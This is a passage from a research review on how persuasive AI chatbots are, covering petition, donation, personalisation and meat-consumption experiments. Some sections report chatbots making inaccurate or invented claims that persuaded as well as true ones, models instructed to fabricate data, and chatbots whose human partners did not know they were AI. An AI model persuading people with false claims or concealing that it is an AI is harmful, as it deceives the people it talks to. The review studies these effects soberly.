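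The setting also helped, because the researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to stay and read what the chatbot wrote. Outside a paid survey, most people would probably close the window. Suppose a charity emails its supporters a link to a chatbot and one in twenty starts a conversation. An effect of 20 percentage points would then bring in one extra signature for every 100 emails. Simon (2026) argues more generally in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder than the experiments suggest.

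One of the petitions, "End suffering for mother pigs", came from the farm-animal charity Compassion in World Farming and appeared in both experiments. The others covered causes such as facial recognition, child poverty and tree protection. The main statistical model gives each petition its own starting rate of signing but estimates a single effect across all eight, so the 19.7-point effect is an average, and the effect for the pig petition could be higher or lower. With about 1,240 participants per petition in March, an estimate for the pig petition alone would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

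Signing the pig petition is also closer to voting than to buying, so the vote-buy gap applies here. Someone could sign after a good conversation and still buy their usual bacon. The petition result is therefore encouraging about civic action for animals, but it is weak evidence about what people will buy.

### Eight ways of asking

In March the researchers tested eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants, against a comparison group of about 2,000. They took the strategies from research on psychology and political persuasion and wrote each one into the chatbot's instructions.

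| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do |
|---|---|
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images and talk of injustice |
| If-then planning | Get the person to settle when, where and how they would act |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who turns values into action |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge |
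| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing |
| Information about the issue | Give new facts, evidence and expert findings about the cause |
| Information about impact | Show what one person's action achieves |
| All combined | Use any of the other strategies, or none, as the conversation went |

All eight strategies raised petition signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points. Much of the 7.5-point gap between the weakest and the strongest could be luck, since a gap of about 4 points would be expected with samples of this size even if all eight worked equally well. The remaining differences are small compared with the effect of having a persuasive conversation at all.

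Two of the strategies start from what a person already values. Identity labelling tells people that they are the sort of person who acts on their values, and commitment escalation begins with values that the person and the chatbot agree on. Neither was much more effective than presenting facts about the issue, which is evidence against the idea that appeals to a person's own values have a special power over behaviour. If-then planning, which has been studied separately as a way to help people reach their goals, had little room to help here because participants could sign within minutes and had nothing to plan.

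The eight conversations may also have been more alike than their instructions. Every chatbot was trying to get a signature, and a chatbot told to stick to facts can still praise someone for caring about pigs. People who care about a cause may think of their own values once the conversation turns to it. If so, the strategy would make little difference, and people would sign because the conversation drew their attention to the cause and then gave them an easy chance to act.

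### Changing opinions and getting signatures

The chatbots also changed people's attitudes in both experiments, but the effects on attitudes did not predict the effects on behaviour. The correlation between the two was 0.05 in one analysis and 0.18 in the other. Even at 0.18, the effect on attitudes accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the effect on behaviour. The researchers first noticed this in an exploratory analysis of the September data, then preregistered the analysis for March, committing to it before they collected the data.

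As in earlier research, chatbots that provided information were especially good at changing attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that information drove the effect on behaviour. An organisation that chose its chatbot by how much it shifted opinions could easily choose the wrong one for collecting signatures.

Low correlations are partly to be expected because the data are noisy and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced. When true differences are small, sampling error can hide a real relationship. The results do show that measuring attitudes is a poor substitute for measuring behaviour when researchers want to know which persuasion makes people act. They don't show that opinions are irrelevant to action, since someone who thinks a petition is foolish is unlikely to sign it.

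The limits of a rating scale may also make changes in ratings and behaviour look unrelated. Someone who rates the pig petition 7 out of 7 before the chat cannot rate it higher afterwards, but can still go from not signing to signing. Someone who starts at 2 can rise to 4 and still not want to sign. The same conversation would then change the first group's behaviour and the second group's ratings.

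The effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who had supported the petition before the conversation, which fits this explanation. In the September analysis, supporters were those who gave a rating above 5 out of 7. This suggests that the chatbots mostly mobilised people who agreed but had not yet acted. However, the comparison was exploratory. The researchers did not assign people to be supporters, and supporters differ from others in ways that might make them easier to persuade, such as interest in politics or trust in charities.

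Whether the extra signatures made people's actions more consistent with their values depends on who signed. By the measure of consistency from the start of the report, the gain equals the average effect minus twice the part that comes from people who don't hold the value, because their signatures raise the average but lower consistency. Consistency would rise by the full 19.7 points if all the extra signatures came from people who held the value, by about 10 points if a quarter came from people who did not want to sign such a petition, and not at all if half did. These shares are only illustrations, but they show why the concentration among prior supporters matters more to this question than the average effect.

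Support for a petition is also an imperfect measure of a person's values. A participant may care a great deal about pigs but rate the petition 4 out of 7 because they have never heard of the problem or doubt that petitions work. If a chatbot gives this person accurate information and they sign, they have acted on a value they already held, but the analysis would count them as a non-supporter. Conversely, a participant can easily give "protect trees" a 6 without caring much about trees. Researchers could separate these cases by also asking beforehand how important the value is to the person and how it ranks against their other values.

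These experiments are still better evidence than the meat trials because they recorded people's support before the conversation. Most of the meat trials can't show whether the people who changed had wanted to. The petition and donation experiments also observed a real act and assigned people at random, but they don't show whether the signers were glad a month later that they had signed.

### AI against professional fundraisers

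*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders, first on opinions and then on donations. In three experiments on opinions, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy position, discussed it by text with a chatbot or a human, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group had a neutral chat. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

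The humans included the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 of them came back for coaching. They could practise against the chatbot, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

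| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Attitudes and actions were only weakly related in the petition experiments, so these wins could have meant little for behaviour. The fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers to raise funds for Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, a chatbot instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, each participant could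 give any part of a £1 study bonus to the charity.

People who talked to a professional canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus than those who had a neutral chat (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 11.6). Those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 points more than the neutral group (16.6 to 26.0). Since the bonus was £1, the AI raised about 21p more per person than the neutral chat and about 15p more than the canvassers. The comparison between the AI and the canvassers is more precise than either comparison with the neutral chat, which only 341 of the 2,888 participants had.

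Most of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher with the AI. Because nobody could give more than £1, those extra donors account for at most about 6p of the 15p difference. The rest must come from people giving more than they would have given to a canvasser. This looks more like mobilisation than conversion, although the experiment did not record how much participants thought they ought to give.

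The text-chat format favoured the AI. Fundraisers who rely on their voice and presence could use neither, and the chat software stopped everyone from pasting in text. The canvassers also could not type while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues say the results might differ in spoken or face-to-face conversation, or with persuaders people already know and trust. Participants were also donating from a bonus they had just received, which was probably easier than giving from their own bank accounts.

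Afterwards, participants rated their conversation partner on seven techniques, the same ones as in the petition strategies apart from the combination. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. The largest differences were in helping people plan when and how to act (15.0 points) and building up commitments (12.6 points), neither of which its instructions had covered. However, people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation more highly, so the ratings are weak evidence about what the AI did differently.

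### What remained months later

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back, gave them a new £1 bonus and let them donate again. They detected no effect of the earlier conversation with either the AI or a canvasser. The AI group gave 1.4 percentage points more than the canvasser group, with a confidence interval of −2.2 to 5.0 points. This is consistent with a small lasting advantage, but not with one near the original 14.7 points.

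This result counts against the hope that ten minutes with a persuasive chatbot would make people more likely to act on their concern for children whenever the chance came up. It doesn't mean that they regretted their first gift. They may have felt they had done their share, or forgotten the conversation.

The effects on opinions also faded. Among the 2,782 people who rated the policy positions again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered this follow-up, but it came later than the one- and two-month follow-ups in earlier research on AI conversations. A lasting shift is also hard to explain as politeness toward the researchers.

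A petition signature still counts after the signer has forgotten the chat, so it matters little if the chat's effect fades. But someone who wants to eat less meat faces the choice again at every meal. If the effect disappears within months, they would need either repeated conversations or a change that takes no further effort. If these results carry over to food, a chatbot would do better to help someone change a standing grocery order once than to leave them with strong feelings about farm animals. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or whether people would stop listening, and Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a question for future research.

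### Accurate and inaccurate claims

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come mainly from how much it can write. The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points and it did no better than the coached debaters.

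The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims explained 89% of the variation in how far each group shifted opinions. The average number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. They were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying or inventing things when a larger share of that persuader's claims was inaccurate (r = 0.05). Their sense of having learned a lot was linked just as closely to false claims as to true ones.

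These are associations, because nobody randomly assigned true and false claims. A model that writes a lot may be persuasive for other reasons and also make more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues identified and checked the claims with an automated system, which will have made some errors. Still, if falsehoods had put people off much, inaccurate claims should have been associated with less persuasion, and there was no sign of that.

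Accuracy varied widely between models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Whoever chooses and instructs the chatbot therefore has much more control than the audience over whether the audience hears the truth.

A false claim is a problem for value-consistent change even when the resulting act appears to match the person's values. Suppose someone who cares about poor children gives their £1 because a chatbot overstated what the money would buy. Researchers would record the gift as consistent with a stated value, but the donor might have chosen another charity or kept the money if they had known the facts. Similarly, a shopper might pay more for eggs because a chatbot exaggerated how well the hens live. Researchers can catch this by checking the chatbot's claims and telling participants about any errors before asking whether they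 stand by what they did.

In the petition experiments, information did not seem to be what got people to sign. If attention and an easy opportunity to sign matter most, a chatbot could stick to a few well-checked facts and lose few signatures. That would help honest campaigners, but no experiment has yet compared signing rates after a short, carefully checked conversation with those after a long, careless one.

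### Giving without trust

People may also donate when they don't much like the way they were asked. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people in the EU and the UK who had given to charity before talk for three minutes with a chatbot representing a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and an emotional or rational style. All versions had instructions to make up realistic data or stories, and the pessimistic ones also had to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope.

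Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give to the charity. The amounts did not differ significantly across the eight versions (p = .07). In a comparison of only the two attitudes, people who talked to pessimistic chatbots gave slightly more than those who talked to optimistic ones (p = .05), but attitude accounted for only about 1% of the variation in donations. Genç and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Every group talked to a persuasive chatbot, so we can't tell whether the conversations raised donations.

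The effects on how people felt were clearer. Participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots less, considered them less competent, and reported a worse mood after talking to them. Donations were €0.97 higher for each additional point of trust and €0.92 higher for each additional point of competence. If these relationships were causal, the lower ratings should have reduced donations to the pessimistic chatbots by about €0.55 per person. But those chatbots raised at least as much as the optimistic ones, so either something else made up the difference or trust affects giving less than it appears to. Participants rated trust after deciding how much to give, so those who gave more may have rated their chatbot as more trustworthy to justify the gift.

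Genç and colleagues suggest that people gave partly to relieve the bad mood the pessimistic chatbot had caused. They did not test this, and the psychological theory behind it is disputed. If they are right, such a gift reflects how the person wanted to feel more than how much they value wildlife. The evidence is too weak to show that gloomy chatbots raise more money, but it is enough to show that researchers can't infer from a gift that the giver trusted or welcomed the appeal.

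Another part of the experiment is a better model for future research. Before the chat, each participant named a charity they preferred. Afterwards, they divided a further virtual €10 between that charity and the chatbot's. A larger share for the chatbot's charity therefore meant less money for a cause the person had already chosen, though an ordinary donation experiment would count that share as a success. The split differed only marginally across the eight versions (p = .05), and no two versions differed significantly.

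Donors may also object to an AI asking them for money. *Donor Perceptions of AI* (Chappell and Koshy, 2026), a survey of 1,020 American donors by fundraising consultants, found that 70.2% were concerned about AI bots that pose as humans on behalf of a charity. If a charity announced that it used AI, 32.3% said they would be less likely to give and 11.0% said more likely. Such answers may predict actual giving no better than answers about eggs predict shopping, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that labeling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. But the people who gave to Save the Children in their experiment did not know whether they were talking to an AI, and some might have objected if they had. A follow-up that told donors whether they had talked to an AI and offered them refunds would show how many still wanted to give.

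## Fitting the message to the person

A chatbot can write a different message for every person at almost no extra cost, and many people who worry about AI persuasion expect this to be its main strength. In experiments so far, personalisation has added little. The word covers three different things in these experiments, only one of which involves the person's own values.

### Three meanings of personalisation

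A system can tailor a message to personal data, such as age, politics or personality. It can also respond to what the person says in a conversation, or appeal to values the person stated beforehand. The invented messages below are for a shopper about to buy eggs from caged hens.

| Basis of the message | What the system knows | Invented message |
|---|---|---|
| None (generic) | Nothing | "Free-range hens can go outdoors. Why not try free-range eggs this week?" |
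| Personal data | The shopper is 35 and has two children | "Busy parents need an easy breakfast. Free-range eggs are ready in four minutes." |
| Replies | The shopper has just said that free-range eggs cost too much | "For the six eggs you buy each week, free-range would cost about 60p more. Could you try one box?" |
| Stated values | The shopper wrote last month that no animal should live in a cage | "You wrote that no animal should live in a cage. These eggs come from caged hens. The free-range ones are on the next shelf." |

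The message for busy parents would sell caged eggs just as well. Only the last message depends on what the shopper cares about.

In practice the three overlap. A chatbot can ask about values during a conversation, and campaigners often guess people's values from their politics. These guesses may be wrong, and they aren't values people have stated themselves.

A message can also fit someone's values without helping them act on those values. A patriotic shopper might hear that patriots buy free-range eggs from British farms, but patriotism gives them no reason to choose free-range. The value has to be relevant to the purchase itself for the change to be value-consistent.

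### Personal data

The best-known evidence for using personal data comes from a debating experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 900 participants spent about ten minutes debating another participant or GPT-4, an LLM, on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

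With the personal data, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human without it (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This comparison combines the effect of the data with the effect of debating an AI instead of a human. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Its odds were 48.7% higher with the data, with an interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (p = .07). This estimate comes from an *Author Correction* (2026), which fixed a calculation error that had led the original article to report the difference as statistically significant. Personal data may well have helped GPT-4, but 150 debates per condition were too few to tell. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

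Later research has relied on the wrong comparison. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as the benefit of personalisation and personalises the text in all of its AI conditions. Participants described an important value and why it mattered to them, which is the information needed to test whether fitting a text to someone's values helps. But only the control group got a text that wasn't personalised, and that text was neutral, so the design can't separate the effect of the fit from the effect of persuasive text in general.

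A much larger study had enough participants to detect even a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, had 76,977 people in Britain talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put each person's initial rating of the issue, and their written reasons for it, into the model's instructions.
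- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political facts.
- They trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point in any experiment. The models often had participants' own reasons as well as their demographics, so the result is also some evidence against the idea that knowing why people hold an opinion makes them much easier to persuade. But those were reasons for a view on one political issue, and it may be hard to tell from them what the person values most.

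Instructions and training mattered more than tailoring the message to the person. Telling a model to give facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Training aimed at persuasion added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of open-source models. It used a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Two versions of GPT-4o, identical except for their developer's later training, differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinions.

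These gains came with more false claims. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. When told to use information, the newer version got 62% of its claims right, compared with 78% under other instructions. Combining the most persuasive settings would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate. The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

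Personalisation can only help if different messages work for different people, and some arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a charity has several messages, and each person responds *d* points more to the one that suits them than to the others. The best single message suits a share *s* of people, and a personalising system picks the right message for a share *q*. The gain from personalising is then

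(*q* − *s*)*d*.

Suppose the best single message suits a share *s* = 0.6 of people, a system picks the right message for a share *q* = 0.8, and a suitable message works *d* = 2 points better than an unsuitable one. With these invented values, personalising adds (*q* − *s*) × *d* = 0.4 points on average. The gain shrinks if people respond alike, or if one message already suits most of them. If *q* is lower than *s*, personalising does worse than sending everyone the same message.

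Studies of donations and advertising are fairly consistent with this account. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in which about 650 Americans each saw six short posts for cancer charities and could give away a 10-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some were written to suit the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were written to suit a very different reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, left-leaning woman with no religion.

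In the first experiment, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, and posts written for the wrong reader reduced donations. In the second, each personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for those aimed at the wrong reader. The gain over a generic post was about a quarter of a cent.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* tested AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms and found that adapting them to four demographic groups did not significantly increase engagement. By contrast, *How persuasive is personalized advertising?* (Yeo, Chu and Li, 2025) pooled 53 experiments and found that personalised advertising generally improves attitudes and intentions more than generic advertising does, though intentions are a weaker test than clicks or purchases. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large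 Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) doesn't show whether personalisation helps, because it compared LLMs with humans rather than personalised messages with generic ones.

Data about what people do may be more useful than data about who they are. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) reports a randomised field experiment with 233 university residents in Beijing. One group received weekly text feedback on their energy use. Another received a report with suggestions that an LLM based on their profile, recent consumption and earlier messages. The second group used 0.56 kilowatt-hours less electricity per room per day than the first (p = .014).

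The outcome is a measured behaviour, and the effect is large. But the LLM's messages contained practical advice and estimated savings, which the plain feedback lacked. A third group given equally detailed advice written for the average resident would have shown whether the tailoring mattered.

### Replies in conversation

Conversations persuade people more than fixed texts do. In the *Science* study, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. With GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the conversation moved them 3.6 points more.

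Some of that advantage probably comes from length. The conversations averaged about nine minutes, which allows for many more facts than 200 words do, and the number of factual claims strongly predicted persuasion in this study. To isolate the effect of answering the person, researchers could show some participants the transcript of someone else's conversation. They would read as many claims, but none in reply to their own objections.

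The environmental evidence is less encouraging. Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, randomly assigned about 1,200 American adults to a personalised chat, a generic chat or a plain statement about climate change and plastic. The personalised chatbot first asked for details such as age, hobbies and location, then about the person's views on climate change and what kept them from acting more sustainably. Each format used one of four approaches:

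- asking people to imagine their future selves
- appealing to morals and social norms
- suggesting specific actions
- leaving the approach to the LLM

Among the 1,129 people in the analysis, only two results reached statistical significance. The generic chat slightly raised scores on a scale of sustainable consumption, and the personalised chat slightly raised intentions when it asked people to imagine their future selves. With nine outcomes and so many combinations of format and approach, two such results could easily be due to chance.

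Doudkin and colleagues suggest that one short session may be too little to shift long-held views. The personalised chat also spent the first two of its five rounds collecting personal details, which left less time to persuade, and knowing someone's hobbies is unlikely to make up for that.

The researchers ran the same experiment on LLMs answering as if they were people. Some were given the real participants' profiles and others were given invented ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, pro-environmental intentions rose by about 0.01 among real people, 0.11 among simulations of those people and 0.19 among simulations of invented people. The simulations also changed their answers about how much single-use plastic they used, although a chat of a few minutes can't change that. Real people's answers to that question barely changed.

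Doudkin and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulations lean toward the socially desirable answer. They add that LLMs may fail to capture people's entrenched beliefs and resistance to change. A simulated shopper has no habits to break and gives up nothing by promising to be greener. Using real profiles reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it.

The researchers chose their four approaches after 15,000 simulated interactions, and dropped scientific information because it did less well in them. But in the *Science* study, which tested real people on political issues, providing information was the most persuasive approach. A developer who tunes a chatbot on simulated shoppers could also drop an approach that works on real people.

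### Values the person has stated

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) fitted conversations to people's moral values. They randomly assigned 2,877 American adults to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. Beforehand, everyone filled in a questionnaire on five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The chatbot received each person's answers and instructions to build its case on the concerns that mattered most to them. After about six exchanges, participants rated their feelings toward transgender people, their support for legal protections and their willingness to take actions such as signing a petition.

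The conversations raised support by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure and the statistical model. Feelings toward transgender people warmed by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. A week later, most of the effect had gone, and none of the estimates that adjusted for dropouts was statistically significant. During the first session, 12.2% of the conversation group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Under worst-case assumptions about those who left, only the effect on intended actions stays above zero.

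The control group had no conversation and went straight to the final questions. The effect therefore includes every influence of a persuasive conversation, such as new facts, attention to the subject and a wish to please the researchers. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that without a generic conversation for comparison, they can't isolate the effect of fitting the message to a person's values.

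They looked for clues in the transcripts. People whose top two concerns matched the chatbot's top two warmed by 4.8 points more than people with no overlap, after adjustment for politics, initial feelings and other differences. However, they did not randomly assign the overlap. About nine in ten conversations focused most on fairness, whatever the person had said mattered to them, so a good match often meant that the person already cared about fairness. Such people may be easier to persuade on this subject, and the adjustments can remove only part of that difference. People also steer conversations, so someone whose view was already changing might have started talking about fairness and led the chatbot to do the same.

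Two studies of climate messages come closer to testing the fit between message and person. In *Red, blue, and morally alike* (2026), Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,455 people, comparing messages fitted to a person's actual top moral value with messages fitted to a presumed one. Fitting the message to the actual value modestly improved outcomes such as concern and policy support, but presuming the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

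Most liberals and conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion, so *s* in the formula above is large. A single message about care would already suit most people, which limits what personalisation can add.

*Green and Good?*, a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, found no benefit from matching a climate message to the reader's moral concerns, but a mismatch made the message seem less effective. The *Science* study also tested moral reframing, or presenting an argument in terms of the audience's moral values. Models told to do this were significantly less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. But they had no record of participants' moral values, so they had to guess them.

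A wrong guess can therefore do more harm than a right one does good, although posts aimed at the wrong reader did no worse than generic ones in the second donation experiment. Campaigners often have to guess. *Personalizing Moral Reframing in Interpersonal Conversation* notes how hard it is for organisations to predict which values matter to which citizens. A chatbot can ask people what they value, which may be its most useful advantage here.

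### Isolating the effect of fit

No experiment described here isolates the effect on behaviour of fitting a message to a person's stated values. Reinero and colleagues come closest, but they measured attitudes, which predicted behaviour poorly in the petition experiments. In those experiments, strategies built on people's own values also got hardly more signatures than plain facts did.

A better test would need at least two values that favour the same purchase. For example, free-range eggs from a small local farm could appeal to people who care about hens or about local farming. Several weeks before the test, participants would rank these values and say which eggs they think each value calls for. Researchers would then randomly assign each person a message about hens or one about local farming, with the same length, facts about the eggs and request. If the matched message quotes something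 the person wrote earlier, the mismatched message should quote something else they wrote. Otherwise the test couldn't separate the effect of fit from the effect of being quoted.

Suppose the shares buying the free-range eggs were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Person's top value | Message about hens | Message about local farming |
|---|---|---|
| Hen welfare | 30% | 26% |
| Local farming | 24% | 26% |

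The matched message does better by 4 points in the top row and 2 points in the bottom row, so if the two groups are equally large, the average effect of fit is 3 points. Comparing messages within each row removes differences between the two kinds of people, and averaging the rows cancels any general advantage of one message over the other. If everyone had received the matched message, as in the experiment by Crabtree and colleagues, researchers would have seen only the 30% in the top row and the 26% in the bottom row, and could not have calculated the effect.

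The trial also needs a group that gets a generic message with the same facts. Matched messages might beat mismatched ones just because the mismatched ones put people off. In that case, a shop or charity would do just as well with one message for everyone. Another group that gets a neutral message would show whether any of the messages changed what people bought.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point effect, researchers would need about 3,400 people to receive matched messages and as many to receive mismatched ones. Detecting a 1-point effect would take roughly nine times as many people.

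## AI conversations about eating meat

Several research teams have had chatbots talk to people about eating meat, so we have some direct evidence of the effects and don't have to infer them entirely from petitions, donations and films. But the studies are small, and those that used LLMs mostly measured what people said. The trials that tracked people's eating for weeks used older chatbots that sent scripted messages.

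### Beliefs before and after one chat

In the preprint *Changes in Attitudes Toward Meat Consumption*, Karakaş and Jaeger (2025) asked 101 people about meat before and after a brief, open-ended conversation with ChatGPT-4o. Afterwards, participants reported a weaker commitment to eating meat and weaker beliefs that eating it is necessary and natural. Their beliefs that it is normal and nice did not weaken.

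People use all four beliefs to justify eating meat, and changing a belief is one way to relieve cognitive dissonance. An LLM can dispute that meat is necessary by explaining how people get protein without it. It has fewer arguments against "normal", since most people do eat meat, or against "nice", which is a matter of taste. The difficulty with "nice" may make it harder to change what people eat, since taste matters to nearly every shopper.

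Karakaş and Jaeger call the work a proof of concept. They compared people's answers before and after the chat, so anything else that happened in between could have contributed to the change. People who answer the same questions before and after a conversation about meat can also guess how their answers are expected to change. A control group that chatted about something else would have shown how much people's answers shift without that conversation.

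### Comparing ways of making the case

*LLMs as Scalable Tools for Interactive Consumer Behavior Experiments* reports two experiments on persuasion strategies. In one, an LLM chose how to persuade people about iPhones and Android phones. In the other, the researchers told it which strategy to use in a conversation about either eating meat or shopping at Amazon versus Walmart.com. Facts and information worked particularly well, while openly manipulative strategies, including appeals to social consensus, worked less well. People who already trusted AI were easier to persuade, and those who resisted tended to feel that the AI was manipulating them.

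The researchers also report that the conversations shifted "actual behavioral choices". This is the only LLM experiment on meat described here with such a result, but the phrase could cover anything from choosing a shop to choosing lunch. A choice between Amazon and Walmart isn't evidence about eating meat, and even a meatless choice would be a single decision made right after the chat.

The success of persuading people with facts may not carry over to what they eat either. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the full account of the petition experiments, found that learning was associated with changes in attitudes but not in behaviour.

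Antonia Gefahrt's master's thesis, which Kaplan summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared two approaches to animal advocacy. Abolitionists want all use of animals to end now, while new welfarists work towards that goal gradually. Gefahrt randomly assigned 216 people to one approach or the other and gave each person a video message and a chat. Chatbots played the advocates, according to AR Conference's *Abolitionism vs. new welfarism* (2025), the announcement of a talk on the work.

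The abolitionist approach caused more negative feelings towards vegans and more rejection of vegan products than the gradual approach. The gradual approach showed only a trend towards stronger intentions to eat fewer animal products. Both groups heard a case for animals, so the experiment can compare the two approaches but can't show whether either is better than saying nothing.

Gefahrt's analysis links these reactions to how much people felt the advocate threatened their rights. The gradual approach is also closer to what most people say they value. Most Europeans want better protection for farmed animals, which is compatible with continuing to eat them. A chatbot that tells such people to give up all animal products at once is arguing for a value other than the one they stated.

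A chatbot has to find out what a person values before it can ask for the right thing, and an early LLM was not especially good at this. In *Should I go vegan*, Chockkalingam, Hossein Alavi and colleagues (2025) had people discuss everyday dilemmas, such as whether to become vegan, with GPT-4 or a human persuader who knew nothing about them beforehand. GPT-4 came across as more persuasive and more empathetic, but the humans were better at discovering new information about the person. Models have improved a lot since then, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that a newer one out-persuaded professional fundraisers, but a chatbot can be persuasive without trying to learn about the other person.

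Two other LLM studies on meat are less directly relevant. *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat* (Ou, Ho and Wijaya, 2025) tested a chatbot that corrected false claims about meat grown from animal cells. When the correction presented both sides, people found it more credible if the chatbot carried signs of expertise. Credibility was linked to people's attitudes toward this meat and their intentions to eat it. Developers can easily add signs of expertise to any chatbot, even one that gives bad information.

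*What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) compared a hypothetical restaurant's menu with versions redesigned by LLMs, measuring customers' satisfaction and the use of animal products. The study did not test persuasive conversation. Choosing a dish is closer to eating than rating a belief is, but participants did not have to eat the dishes they chose.

### Scripted messages and food diaries

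Before LLMs were widely available, psychologists used simple chatbots to send people daily messages about meat. In *Informational and emotional daily messages to reduce red and processed meat consumption*, Carfora, Bertolotti and Catellani (2019) randomly assigned 180 young adults to receive one of three kinds of message every morning for two weeks. One group received information about how eating too much red and processed meat affects health and the environment. Another received messages meant to make them anticipate regret about the same consequences. The control group received messages about sugar.

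The researchers asked participants about their meat consumption before the messages, right after them and two months later. Participants also kept food diaries for the two weeks after the messages ended. At the two-month follow-up, the group that received regret messages had cut down on meat compared with the control group, but the group that received information had not. Each group had about 60 people, so this is weak evidence that regret works better than facts, especially since imagining regret had no clear advantage in the much larger petition experiments.

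*Two Birds, One Stone* (Wolstenholme, Poortinga and Whitmarsh, 2020) describes a similar trial with 320 British students who ate at least three portions of red or processed meat a week. A Facebook chatbot messaged them at 8 am and 5 pm every day for two weeks. Three groups read about how eating less of this meat would benefit their health, the environment or both, and tried to keep to two portions a week. The control group received only reminders to fill in a food diary, and the researchers asked them not to change their diet.

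The students ate about seven servings of meat a week at the start. The table shows the change in their reported weekly servings, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

| Messages | Change by the second week of messages | Change one month after the messages | Difference from control group at one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | +0.3 | −2.0 | |
| Health | −3.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 (p = .14) |
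| Environment | −2.8 | −3.1 | −1.1 (p = .10) |
| Both | −3.0 | −3.7 | −1.7 (p = .009) |

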